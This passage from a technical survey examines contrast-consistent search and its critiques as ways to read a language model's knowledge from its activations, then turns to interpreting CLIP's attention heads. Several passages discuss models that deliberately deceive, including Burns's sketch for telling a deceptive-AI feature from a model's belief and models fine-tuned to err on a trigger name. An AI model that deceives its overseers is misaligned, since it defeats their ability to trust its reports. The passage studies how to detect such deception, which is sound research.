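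Finding the direction took little data, sometimes only a single contrast pair, although results with so few examples varied widely between datasets. Burns and colleagues also tried two simpler methods, which start from the difference *c*⁺ − *c*⁻ for each pair. One takes the direction along which these differences vary most (the top principal component) and reached 70.1% on the same five models. The other searches for a direction along which the differences fall into two tight clusters, and reached 70.2%.

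Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature that accounts for much of the variation between the members of contrast pairs, which would explain why CCS needs so little data. But CCS beat the two simpler methods by only about one point, even though neither of them uses the consistency and confidence losses. Most of its success must therefore come from what all three methods share, the contrast pairs and the subtraction of the means. The small difference also raises the possibility that these methods find whatever varies most within the pairs, which in these datasets happened to be closely related to the right answer.

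According to the paper, CCS needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and that does so while processing the statement. Burns and colleagues say it is not clear when these conditions hold. They did not test actively deceptive models because they knew of no suitable test.

### Burns's argument for models that know more than people

In *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), an essay that accompanied the paper, Collin Burns explains why he thought the approach might also work on questions whose answers nobody knows. He does not think the paper's results show that current models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense, or that CCS can separate a model's beliefs from what a person would say. He adds that CCS sometimes does no better than chance and may be less reliable on autoregressive models, which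 predict text from left to right.

Burns asks the reader to imagine a future language model, "GPT-n", that has become very good at predicting news articles, including future ones. People could not check many of its claims, so their ratings could not be used to train it to be truthful. An unsupervised method uses no ratings, so its procedure is the same whether or not anyone knows the answer. Burns concludes that the method's success on questions people can check is meaningful evidence about how it will perform on questions they can't.

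This evidence carries over only if GPT-n represents truth much as current models represent the answers to easy questions. Burns argues that it will, based on how such models learn. Suppose a text contains several extremely hard questions with correct answers, followed by another hard question. A good enough predictor should continue with the correct answer if it can work it out. To do so, it has to represent that the text so far has been true, just as current models represent a text's sentiment because that helps predict the next words. If this did not happen by default, he thinks a suitable prompt or a change in training could make it happen.

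The argument is plausible, but CCS also requires the model to represent truth along a single direction that a linear probe can find. A model may use the truth of a statement to predict text without representing it that way. Burns himself worries that GPT-n might know a great deal without connecting that knowledge to sentences. He compares this to MuZero, a game-playing program whose superhuman concepts have no link to language.

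Burns's other main worry is that CCS could find human opinion instead of truth, a problem close to the human simulator in ARC's report. Representing what people would say helps a model predict human text, and human opinion is also consistent under negation. For example, someone who believes that cats are mammals will deny that they are not. Burns thinks CCS is likely to find human opinion by default, and he guesses that current models may represent only "what a human would say is true".

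His solution works only if there are few such features. It would often help a model to represent whether a statement is true and whether people would believe it, but seldom whether Bill Gates would. Researchers could then search for all the truth-like features one at a time, requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with those already found. If the model's own belief is among them, they only have to identify it. Burns expects this to take one to three bits of information, enough to choose among two to eight candidates. He thinks that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference.

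To choose between the features without labels, Burns suggests using questions that no person can answer. A feature that represents human opinion should then give a probability of about 50%, while one that represents the model's belief should give a probability close to 0% or 100%. He credits the idea to Beth Barnes. The test fails where people are confidently wrong, as in ARC's vault example, because the human-opinion feature would also give a probability close to 0% or 100%.

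Burns also considers a model that represents what a deceptive AI would say. He reasons that lying deliberately requires keeping track of when one is lying. If researchers had found both this feature and the model's belief but could not tell which was which, they could compare how well each one's underlying activations predict when the two disagree. The better predictor would be the deceptive feature. He calls this a very rough sketch.

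The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that few features behave like truth. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) points out that any yes-or-no property should show the same consistency, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy it. A reader of Burns's essay gave a simple example. Suppose a model stores each of *d* unrelated facts along its own direction, with a positive value for the fact and a negative value for its denial. A probe can give each fact either sign and still treat statements and their negations as opposites, so there are 2^*d* candidate probes. With 20 facts, that is more than a million candidates, or 20 bits. The reader did not think real models store facts quite like this, but thought they probably group facts by who believes them, which would also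 produce many combinations.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing Burns's list in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They combined up to 256 unsupervised probes, hoping that at least one would track the right property even if the most salient one did not. In one experiment, they asked the model whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. Most methods' labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of principal components avoided this, and no combination worked reliably across all the datasets. However, Canavan and colleagues took a weighted sum of the candidates, whereas Burns wanted to examine each one and choose.

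## What later tests of contrast-consistent search found

Researchers began testing CCS within months of the CCS paper, and the combined probes that Canavan and colleagues tried are among the latest of these tests. The tests have checked whether the reported accuracies hold up on other models, whether the two losses account for them, and whether an accurate probe has found the model's knowledge or only something that coincides with it. The accuracies have held up on simple tasks, but the evidence that CCS finds knowledge is much weaker.

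### Accuracy on other models and datasets

GPT-J was the only one of Burns and colleagues' six models that was autoregressive, as most current language models are, and CCS reached only 61.7% accuracy on it. Bashkansky et al. also reported poor results on autoregressive models but improved them, replicating an earlier finding by Belrose and Mallen of the research group EleutherAI.

The most detailed replication came in November 2025, when Stefan Schouten and Peter Bloem of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam published *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They applied CCS to layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, an autoregressive model, on nine datasets. For each dataset they trained 30 probes that differed only in their random starting point, using the activation either at the answer or at the full stop after it. These are the mean accuracies in per cent, with the standard deviation across the 30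 probes:

| Dataset | Answer token | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 91 ± 0 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 ± 0 | 99 ± 0 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 93 ± 0 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 82 ± 16 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 71 ± 14 | 85 ± 6 |
| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 59 ± 6 | 48 ± 2 |
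| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 54 ± 6 | 54 ± 7 |

CCS works almost perfectly here on simple factual statements and well on reviews, but it does little better than guessing on COPA and RTE. Some of the averages combine very different results. On SNLI, probes at the answer token ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy depending on where training started. Burns and colleagues trained ten probes and kept the one with the lowest loss, which helps only if probes with lower loss are more accurate.

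The right baseline for these numbers is above 50%. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), Fabien Roger found that probes with random directions average 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. If truth accounts for most of the variation within the contrast pairs, even a random direction will partly separate true from false. Each probe is also scored with both assignments of true and false, and the better score is kept, so no result falls below 50%. Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, but not by a huge margin. He also confirmed that a single CCS probe can classify statements correctly across several datasets.

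Roger also found more than 20 probes at right angles to one another that were about as accurate as the CCS probe. He took this to mean that they use completely different information, but they could all be reading one feature. If a model wrote the same truth value into 20 of the numbers in an activation, with a little noise in each, a probe on each number would be accurate and at right angles to the others. The result does show that the truth direction is not unique, so a researcher who finds one accurate direction may not have found all the information about truth.

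### What the two losses contribute

CCS only narrowly outperformed the two simpler methods in the original paper, which suggested that its losses matter little, as Scott Emmons argued in 2023. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* reports his argument that the top principal component of the pair differences is roughly 97–98% as effective as CCS.

One reason is that the principal component rewards much the same things as the losses. Let *u* = θ · *c*⁺ and *v* = θ · *c*⁻ be the positions of a pair's two statements along a direction θ. The top principal component is the direction of length 1 that maximises

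Var(*u* − *v*) = Var(*u*) + Var(*v*) − 2 Cov(*u*, *v*).

The first two terms are large when the statements lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The covariance is negative when the two statements tend to lie on opposite sides of zero, which resembles consistency. Schouten and Bloem credit this decomposition to Belrose and colleagues.

The first two terms can also mislead the method, because both are large for a direction along which activations vary greatly for an unrelated reason. At the answer token, the top component came within one point of CCS's median accuracy on seven of the nine datasets. At the full stop, however, it scored 51% on cities, 53% on Amazon reviews and 56% on comparisons, while CCS's median was above 90% on all three. The missing information was in lower-ranked components, with the second scoring 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scoring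 94% on comparisons. Emmons's point therefore holds for the original experiments but not for every choice of token.

Schouten and Bloem also trained probes with one loss at a time, on the five datasets where CCS does best. Mean accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss. They then tried other ways to stop a probe trained without the confidence loss from giving 0.5 to everything: fixing the length of θ at 1 and removing directions along which the training data do not vary. With these changes, the consistency loss alone still gave only 58% to 77%.

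The confidence loss must therefore have another effect, and they found that it favours directions of high variance. A probability close to 0 or 1 requires θ · *c* to be large in magnitude. If the length of θ is fixed, it must then point in a direction along which the activations are large. On IMDb reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations.

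This helps because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. If two statements lie at 0.01 and −0.01, their probabilities are both close to 0.5 and add up to 1, but the probe has found nothing. What matters is how consistent the pairs are relative to how much the activations vary. To measure this, Schouten and Bloem compare the variation of the sum *u* + *v* with the variation of *u* and *v* separately:

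Σ (*uᵢ* + *vᵢ*)² − Σ (*uᵢ*² + *vᵢ*²) = 2 Σ *uᵢvᵢ*.

A pair at 3 and −3 adds −18 to this total, while a pair at 0.01 and −0.01 adds almost nothing. The best direction is the one with the most negative total. This amounts to keeping the covariance term from the principal component formula and dropping the two terms that favour high variance.

No gradual training is necessary to find it. The total equals θᵀ*M*θ, where *M* = Σ (*cᵢ*⁺*cᵢ*⁻ᵀ + *cᵢ*⁻*cᵢ*⁺ᵀ). Its lowest value for a θ of length 1 occurs at an *eigenvector* of *M*, a direction that the matrix stretches or reverses but does not turn:

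*M*θ = λθ.

A computer can solve this equation directly and pick the solution with the most negative *eigenvalue* λ, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point. The resulting probe improves on CCS more in stability than in accuracy. It matched CCS almost exactly on the datasets where CCS is reliable, and on the others its accuracy fell between CCS's worst and best runs.

In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023), Fry, Fallows and colleagues replaced the losses in CCS with a single loss that has an adjustable setting. At one value of the setting, their probe had nearly the same weights as the CCS probe, and at another there was tentative evidence that it was more accurate.

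The eigenvalues also show why CCS fails on some datasets. If the statements in each pair differ only in truth, one eigenvalue should stand out, as it does for Amazon reviews. On SNLI, many eigenvalues were similar in size, and on COPA, two stood out. Schouten and Bloem examined the COPA examples with the most extreme values along the first of the two corresponding directions and found that it followed sentiment. For example, after a man cuts into a queue, "I confronted him" lay towards one end and "I smiled at him" towards the other. The second direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. The model did represent the answer, but the pairs differed more clearly in sentiment.

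### Any yes-or-no feature has a perfect probe

Sentiment could take the place of truth on COPA because nothing in the CCS losses refers to truth. A team at Google DeepMind proved a general version of this in December 2023. Farquhar and colleagues start from an arbitrary rule *h* that gives each question *q* the value 0 or 1. The rule might be whether the question has an even number of letters. Their first theorem concerns the probe with

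*p*⁺ = *h*(*q*) and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*(*q*).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is ½ (*h*(*q*) + 1 − (1 − *h*(*q*))) = *h*(*q*). A probe that sorts questions by their number of letters would therefore have the lowest possible CCS loss.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so the second theorem covers probes with any probabilities. It begins with an existing probe *p* that gives the answers *f*(*q*), and with an arbitrary set of target answers *g*(*q*). The new probe is

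*p*′ = *p* ⊕ (*f*(*q*) ⊕ *g*(*q*)), where *a* ⊕ *b* = (1 − *a*)*b* + (1 − *b*)*a*.

The formula leaves both probabilities unchanged on questions where *f* and *g* agree, and replaces each *p* with 1 − *p* where they disagree. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The new probe gives the same answers as *g* and has the same loss as the old one. The proof uses a corrected confidence loss, which treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. The original loss rewards only probabilities near 0, and Farquhar and colleagues see no reason for this bias.

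The theorems show that such probes exist, but they do not show that training will find them. CCS can only use a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, and there may be no weighted sum that gives the number of letters in a question. The probe CCS finds depends on what the model represents linearly, how prominent each feature is and how training proceeds. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that nothing in the loss gives a reason to expect CCS to find knowledge, so any case for the method has to rest on experiments. They put the burden of proof on those who expect these linear probes to find knowledge and little else.

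In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that CCS failed to learn which sentences were true in several of their experiments, and sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth. They also argued that consistency alone cannot identify truth.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS learns other features in practice by adding such features to the text. They used three models, mainly Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter autoregressive model, and trained probes from 50 random starting points. For comparison, they also used the top principal component and k-means, a standard clustering method.

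One experiment used contrast pairs made from film reviews, with "Banana" appended to both statements in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both statements in the other half. All the unsupervised methods did well at telling positive reviews from negative ones without the extra words, but accuracy dropped to 50% when the words were added. The principal component and k-means instead detected which word the text ended in, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

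This is puzzling because both statements in a pair end in the same word, while CCS looks for something that differs between them. One of the researchers explained, in the comments on a post about the paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, that the probe detects a combination of the word and the answer. Suppose "positive" and "Banana" each count as +1, and "negative" and "Shed" each count as −1. Multiplying the answer's number by the word's number gives opposite results for the two statements in a pair, since they have the same last word but different answers. A probe that detects this product has a low loss, and its averaged prediction reveals the word.

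Centring doesn't remove the product, because its mean is already zero among statements with the answer "positive". Half of them end in "Banana" and have a product of +1, and the other half have a product of −1. More thorough centring could do harm, because the truth of a statement about a review is also a product of two numbers, one for the review's sentiment and one for the answer. The statement is true when the two match.

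The explanation requires the model to represent the product along a separate direction. The researcher argued that this would be useful because later layers could then compute any yes-or-no function of the two features with a weighted sum. Another participant found this surprising as a general claim about language models, and the researcher agreed that it was speculation beyond these experiments. Schouten and Bloem later found a natural example in Llama-2. For statements about cities with and without the word "not", the model had separate directions for whether the statement is negated, whether the claim without "not" is true, and whether the whole statement is true. The last of these is the product of the other two. However, the truth of a whole statement is obviously useful to a model, unlike the product of an answer and "Banana".

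No real dataset would contain such words, so Farquhar and colleagues tried a prompt closer to ordinary text. It introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

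Farquhar and colleagues caution that the CCS probe may only detect whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text match, rather than what Alice believes. In either case, it does not detect the sentiment.

In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting several texts by topic, correctly except when the topic was a company, and explained that she dislikes capitalism. It never gave her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies, while classifying other topics well. The principal component and k-means mostly stayed correct. This is the best evidence that CCS can pick up a character's point of view, but the effect was less uniform than in the earlier results, appearing with only one method and only some starting points.

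The wording of the prompt mattered even without any added feature. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, accuracy with Chinchilla was poor when the prompt was plain. It improved when the prompt described a professor who interprets every question literally, or gave the same instructions without the professor. For the other models, the differences between prompts were less systematic. A probe for a model's knowledge should not depend on such instructions, and without labels a researcher could not tell which prompt to trust.

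In their post, Farquhar and colleagues report probabilities from a poll of five of the six authors. They are more than 95% confident that CCS is unlikely to directly help make AI systems safe, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. They also reject Burns's hope that only a few features behave like truth, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. A very capable model could also represent the beliefs of other capable AI systems.

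One of their experiments failed to support this. They wrote statements linked to a political stance whose holders have mistaken beliefs, and expected CCS to find those beliefs, but the probes were inconsistent and inaccurate. The researchers suspect the model, the code or the set-up was at fault, and most still give their hypothesis a 90–95% probability, though one gives it 75%. That confidence rests more on argument than on evidence. The experiments with deliberately planted features show that CCS can be distracted, but they don't measure how often a model's ordinary representations of other people's beliefs will distract it.

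They would change their minds if, for example, someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of others, or developed an objective way to tell whether the features a method has found include the model's own knowledge.

### Attempts at repair

In 2024, EleutherAI proposed VINC-S, which builds on the principal component of the pair differences. It adds a term that rewards giving the same answer to different wordings of a question, to address the sensitivity to prompts, and an optional term for labelled examples. Like Schouten and Bloem's method, it solves for the direction directly. But consistency across wordings doesn't show that an answer is the model's own, since someone with a false belief would usually be consistent too.

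Laurito and colleagues (2024) instead changed the centring with a method called Cluster-Norm, which sorts the activations into clusters and then rescales each cluster separately. If the clusters divide the "Banana" texts from the "Shed" texts, every "positive" statement in the "Banana" cluster has the same product of word and answer, so subtracting the mean of those statements removes that product. Information about truth remains as long as each cluster contains both true and false "positive" statements. Laurito and colleagues found that this improved the accuracy of CCS and of the principal component in various settings. But when Canavan and colleagues tried it on maths problems whose prompts included a professor's opinion, it made no appreciable difference.

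Later work also tested whether models still represent the right answer when they give a wrong one. Burns and colleagues could test this only with the misleading prefix, which affected a single model. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on examples where the model answers truthfully and tested them on examples where it does not. In the middle layers, the probes generalized well, whether or not they were trained with labels. They also generalized from easy questions to hard ones.

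These results are better grounds for optimism than the original CCS paper offered, because the researchers knew exactly when and how the models would err. They show that a model can still represent the correct answer in contexts where training has taught it to output something else, but not that this holds for a model that has learned to deceive in some other way. They also give no reason to prefer CCS in particular, since supervised probes succeeded too.

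### Consistency among a model's predictions

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen and colleagues including Collin Burns, looks for consistency in a model's predictions instead of its activations. Its method, *internal coherence maximization* (ICM), labels every example in a dataset "true" or "false" without human labels or a probe. ICM searches for labels that are logically consistent and mutually predictable. Logical consistency means, for example, that two different results for the same sum cannot both be labeled true. Mutual predictability means that the model gives each example's label a high probability when given the other examples with their labels.

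Mutual predictability constrains a feature much more than CCS does. Random labels for a set of unrelated questions could satisfy the CCS losses, but the model could not predict one of those labels from the others. Canavan and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on ICM's labels can match fine-tuning on correct labels when the training set is small.

But the labels may still track something other than truth. If a model can easily recognise left-wing statements, then labelling all of them "true" and the others "false" is highly predictable and may not break any rule of logic. Instead of ICM, which takes a lot of compute to run, Canavan and colleagues tested *bootstrapped few-shot prompting*, in which the model labels some examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt. Earlier work had found that this method's labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

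### Stress tests on less convenient data

Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test datasets make unsupervised methods look better than they are. In these datasets, truth is often the most salient feature, true and false answers are equally common, and every question has an answer. Their February 2026 tests remove these advantages one at a time. The tests cover CCS, the top principal component, combinations of probes, prompting, and a probe trained with labels on the easy task of comparing the sizes of numbers, in the hope that it will carry over to harder tasks.

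To test salient features, they gave Llama 3.1 8B school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In one version, the prompt attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The effect thus seems to depend on how salient a feature is to the model, with an authority's opinion being more salient than style.

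The problem also arose in unaltered text. Most methods followed political leaning in the politicians' statements, and the prompt also did not direct the methods to the right feature in comments from a news site. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity at least about as well as they matched explicitness.

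*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* (Angsten and Hays, 2023) had already reported that CCS needs balanced data. Angsten and Hays set out to replicate the CCS paper and noticed that all its datasets were balanced, so they removed examples until one answer was much more common than the other. Performance fell considerably on IMDb reviews once the split reached 20 to 80, and on RTE once it reached 10 to 90.

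A moderate imbalance does less damage. Suppose a direction gives true statements +1 and false ones −1, and "Yes" is right for 80% of the questions. The mean of the "Yes" statements is then 0.6, and centring leaves the true ones at 0.4 and the false ones at −1.6. Both are still on the correct side of zero, but the true ones are so close to it that a little noise will misclassify many of them. Angsten and Hays add that balancing a dataset requires the labels that CCS is supposed to do without. Their example is asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, where one hopes the answer is nearly always "No".

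Centring should remove the difference between true and false when the maths solutions in the training set are all correct or all incorrect. Canavan and colleagues found that when every solution was correct, CCS and the principal component did significantly worse than on balanced data, as expected. But when every solution was incorrect, both methods did as well as on balanced data or better, which the researchers call surprising.

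They also tested sequences of ten computer commands, some of which download and run malicious software. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers avoided this imbalance because it never used these sequences for training. It reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A companion post, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), notes that results were already low with balanced training data because of other salient features, such as text length.

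For unanswerable questions, Canavan and colleagues mixed the maths solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions a high score, incorrect ones a low score and opinions a score in between. To measure this, they computed

relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores),

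where "all scores" is a mixture with equal parts of maths and politics. The result is close to 100% if all the opinions receive the same middling score, and 50% if the scores for maths and politics have the same distribution. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the unsupervised methods reached a relative confidence of 60%, and neither did the probe trained on comparing numbers.

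CCS mainly separated maths from politics, while bootstrapped prompting ended up classifying all politically liberal answers as correct. Mixing two such different kinds of text is artificial, as the researchers acknowledge, and it made the first failure more likely. The second failure is more worrying for Burns's proposal to identify a model's own belief by its confidence on questions that people cannot answer. If a method assigns as much confidence to matters of opinion as to arithmetic, its confidence does not indicate whether it has found knowledge.

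## Describing the parts of CLIP's image encoder in words

CCS finds a direction in a model's activations, but researchers then have to work out what it represents, and they can mistake sentiment or a character's opinion for truth. CLIP makes this step easier because researchers can compare its image vectors directly with thousands of sentences. In October 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues used this comparison to describe the attention heads in CLIP's image encoder, and they presented the work in a talk at ICLR in 2024. A second paper applied the same idea to neurons.

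### The image vector as a sum

Because each layer adds its update to the activations it receives, the class token's activation after the last layer is a running total. Applying the final matrix *P* to each part of this total gives the image vector *v* as a sum:

*v* = *Pz*₀ + Σ *Paₗ* + Σ *Pmₗ*.

Here *z*₀ is the class token's starting activation, *aₗ* is what the attention heads of layer *l* add to it, and *mₗ* is what the neurons of that layer add. The attention terms split further, because each head adds a weighted sum over positions in the image. Position *i* contributes the following through head *h* of layer *l*:

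*cᵢₗₕ* = *αᵢₗₕ P Wₗₕ zᵢₗ*,

where *α* is the weight that the head gives to the position, *W* is the head's fixed matrix and *zᵢₗ* is the activation at that position when it enters the layer. Adding these vectors up over all positions gives the contribution of one head. Adding them up over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one position. All these vectors lie in the space that CLIP's images and texts share.

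The formula leaves out a normalisation step before *P* that rescales the activation by a factor that depends on the image. Gandelsman and colleagues measure this factor while the model processes the image and then treat it as a constant. The sum is therefore exact for an image the model has processed, but altering one of the terms could change the factor.

These terms are *direct* contributions. A head in an early layer also changes the input to every later layer, and the formula includes that influence in the later layers' terms.

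### Which layers contribute directly

To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues used *mean-ablation*, which replaces a term with its average over many images. The term then carries no information about the particular image. They measured how much this reduced CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training, using three versions of the model of increasing size. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after they averaged all the neuron terms at once:

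| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 70.22 | 75.25 | 77.95 |
| Neuron terms averaged | 67.04 | 74.12 | 76.30 |

Averaging the attention terms of all but the last four layers also made little difference to accuracy, but averaging those of the last four reduced it drastically. The rest of the study therefore focuses on these four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L-14.

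The early layers and the neurons are still necessary, because the late heads collect information that earlier parts of the network compute. This kind of ablation doesn't change that information.

### How TextSpan chooses sentences

TextSpan is the algorithm that describes a head. It starts with a pool of 3,498 sentences about images, such as "Image with a red color". Gandelsman and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a general list, then asked for more examples of patterns they had found, such as colours and letters. They also ran a large set of images through CLIP and recorded the head's contribution to each one. TextSpan first restricts the sentence vectors to the space in which the head's contributions lie, and then proceeds as follows:

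1. For each sentence, it takes the dot product of the sentence's vector with the head's contribution to every image, and computes the variance of the results.
2. It selects the sentence with the highest variance.
3. It removes that sentence's direction from all the contributions and from all the other sentence vectors.
4. It repeats these steps until it has the required number of sentences.

If *r* is the vector of the selected sentence, the third step replaces every other vector *c* with

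*c* − ((*c* · *r*) / ‖*r*‖²) *r*.

TextSpan searches for a set of sentences whose directions together account for as much of the variation in the head's output as possible. No formula gives the best set, so it picks one sentence at a time.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows how this works. Suppose a head contributes (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) to four images, and the pool contains three sentences:

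| Sentence | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector after removal | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A red image" | (1, 0) | 16 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "An orange" | (0.8, 0.6) | 10.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "A round object" | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

TextSpan first selects "A red image", which explains 16 of the total variance of 17. Removing this direction leaves contributions of (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). "An orange" was a close second in the first round, but it overlapped with red, so the removal also took away most of its vector. TextSpan therefore selects "A round object" in the second round.

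Suppose the pool had no sentence about roundness. TextSpan would select "An orange" in the second round, although the remaining variation is not specifically about oranges. The pool limits what the algorithm can find, and a missing sentence can lead to a misleading label instead of no label. Later labels also need more caution than the first, because each describes only the part of its sentence that remains after the removals.

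To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's contribution in ViT-L-14 with its projection onto the directions of the sentences chosen for that head, and replaced every other term with its average. Accuracy was 72.77% with 60 sentences per head, compared with 75.25% for the full model. They describe this as reducing a vector of 768 numbers to 60 dimensions that text can explain.

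The reduction is smaller than it sounds. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) reports that each head's matrix in this model has rank 64, so it can write in only 64 independent directions. Sixty different directions in that space will preserve most of the information, whatever their labels are. The sentences also gave higher accuracy than the most common English words or random vectors at every size tested, starting from ten per head, which is better evidence that the sentences matter.

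### What the heads respond to

These are the first three sentences for some of the heads, with the numbering of layers starting at 0:

| Head | First three sentences | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | A semicircular arch; An isosceles triangle; An oval | Shape |
| Layer 22, head 11 | A charcoal gray color; Sepia-toned photograph; Minimalist white backdrop | Colour |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Alberta, Canada; Photo taken in Rio de Janeiro, Brazil | Location |
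| Layer 23, head 10 | Image with six subjects; Image with four people; An image of the number 3 | Number |
| Layer 20, head 10 | A bowl; A bottle; Nostalgic pathways | None clear |
| Layer 21, head 4 | An image with dogs; A picture of a bridge; A photo with the letter R | None clear |

The roles are not exclusive. Several heads in layers 21 and 22 have lists made up mostly of colours, for example.

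Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for the heads without a clear role. A head may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack sentences about its property, or it may have a role only in combination with other heads. TextSpan cannot distinguish between these explanations because it produces a list of sentences in every case, and a person has to decide whether the sentences have anything in common.

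To check the labels, the researchers retrieved the images for which a head's contribution was most similar to its first sentence, and the images matched the text. They also compared images using a single head's contribution. For the same starting image, a colour head returned pictures of black-and-white objects, and a counting head returned pictures with two objects. These examples show what the heads respond to most strongly, but not how well a label predicts a head's response to an ordinary image.

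### Removing a misleading background

A stronger test is to remove the heads with a given label and check whether the model's behavior changes in the way the label implies. Gandelsman and colleagues did this on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto water and land backgrounds. CLIP tends to misclassify a bird when its background doesn't match. The researchers read the TextSpan lists, marked every head that seemed to deal with location, and replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages.

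The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. For comparison, the researchers removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. These are the figures in per cent:

| | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Random heads removed | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
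| Location heads removed | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

ViT-L-14 gained 25.2 points, but the best random removal gained 10 points on the same model, so the labels account for about 15 points of the gain. Accuracy rose on the misleading pictures, from 47.7% to 72.9% for land birds over water and from 66.2% to 77.8% for water birds over land, but changed by at most one point for birds with matching backgrounds.

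The other two versions did less well on water birds over water, where accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.3% in ViT-H-14 and from 86.1% to 80.5% in ViT-B-16. This would be expected if the classifier had been getting some of those pictures right because of the water.

The experiment shows that the location labels are accurate enough to help edit at least one model, but the researchers had to know beforehand that the background was the problem.

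### Which parts of the image match a sentence

The same sum can be grouped by image position instead of by head. The dot product of each position's contribution with a sentence's vector gives a heatmap of where the image matches the sentence. Gandelsman and colleagues applied a threshold to these heatmaps to outline objects, and compared the outlines with hand-drawn ones for 4,276 ImageNet photographs.

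Their method correctly classified 75.21% of pixels as object or background. GradCAM, the best of the six earlier methods on this measure, reached 70.27%. Their method scored 54.50% on mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap of the predicted and true regions by their combined area, compared with 47.47% for the best earlier method.

Researchers can also make a heatmap for one sentence and one head. For a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest sentence for one location head was "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contributed to it showed the tower. These heatmaps don't strictly show what each original patch contributed, because by the late layers attention has had many chances to bring in information from elsewhere in the picture. But their accurate outlines suggest that the activation at each position still mostly represents what is at that position.

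### Measuring a neuron's effect through later heads

The decomposition into heads reveals almost nothing about neurons, because their direct contributions are nearly the same for every image. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, presented at ICLR in 2025, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) looked for another way to measure what neurons do.

Researchers can also measure a neuron's *indirect effect*, the change in the image vector when they replace the neuron's output with its average and run the rest of the network. This often understates the neuron's role because many neurons encode the same concept and later layers can compensate for a missing one (*self-repair*).

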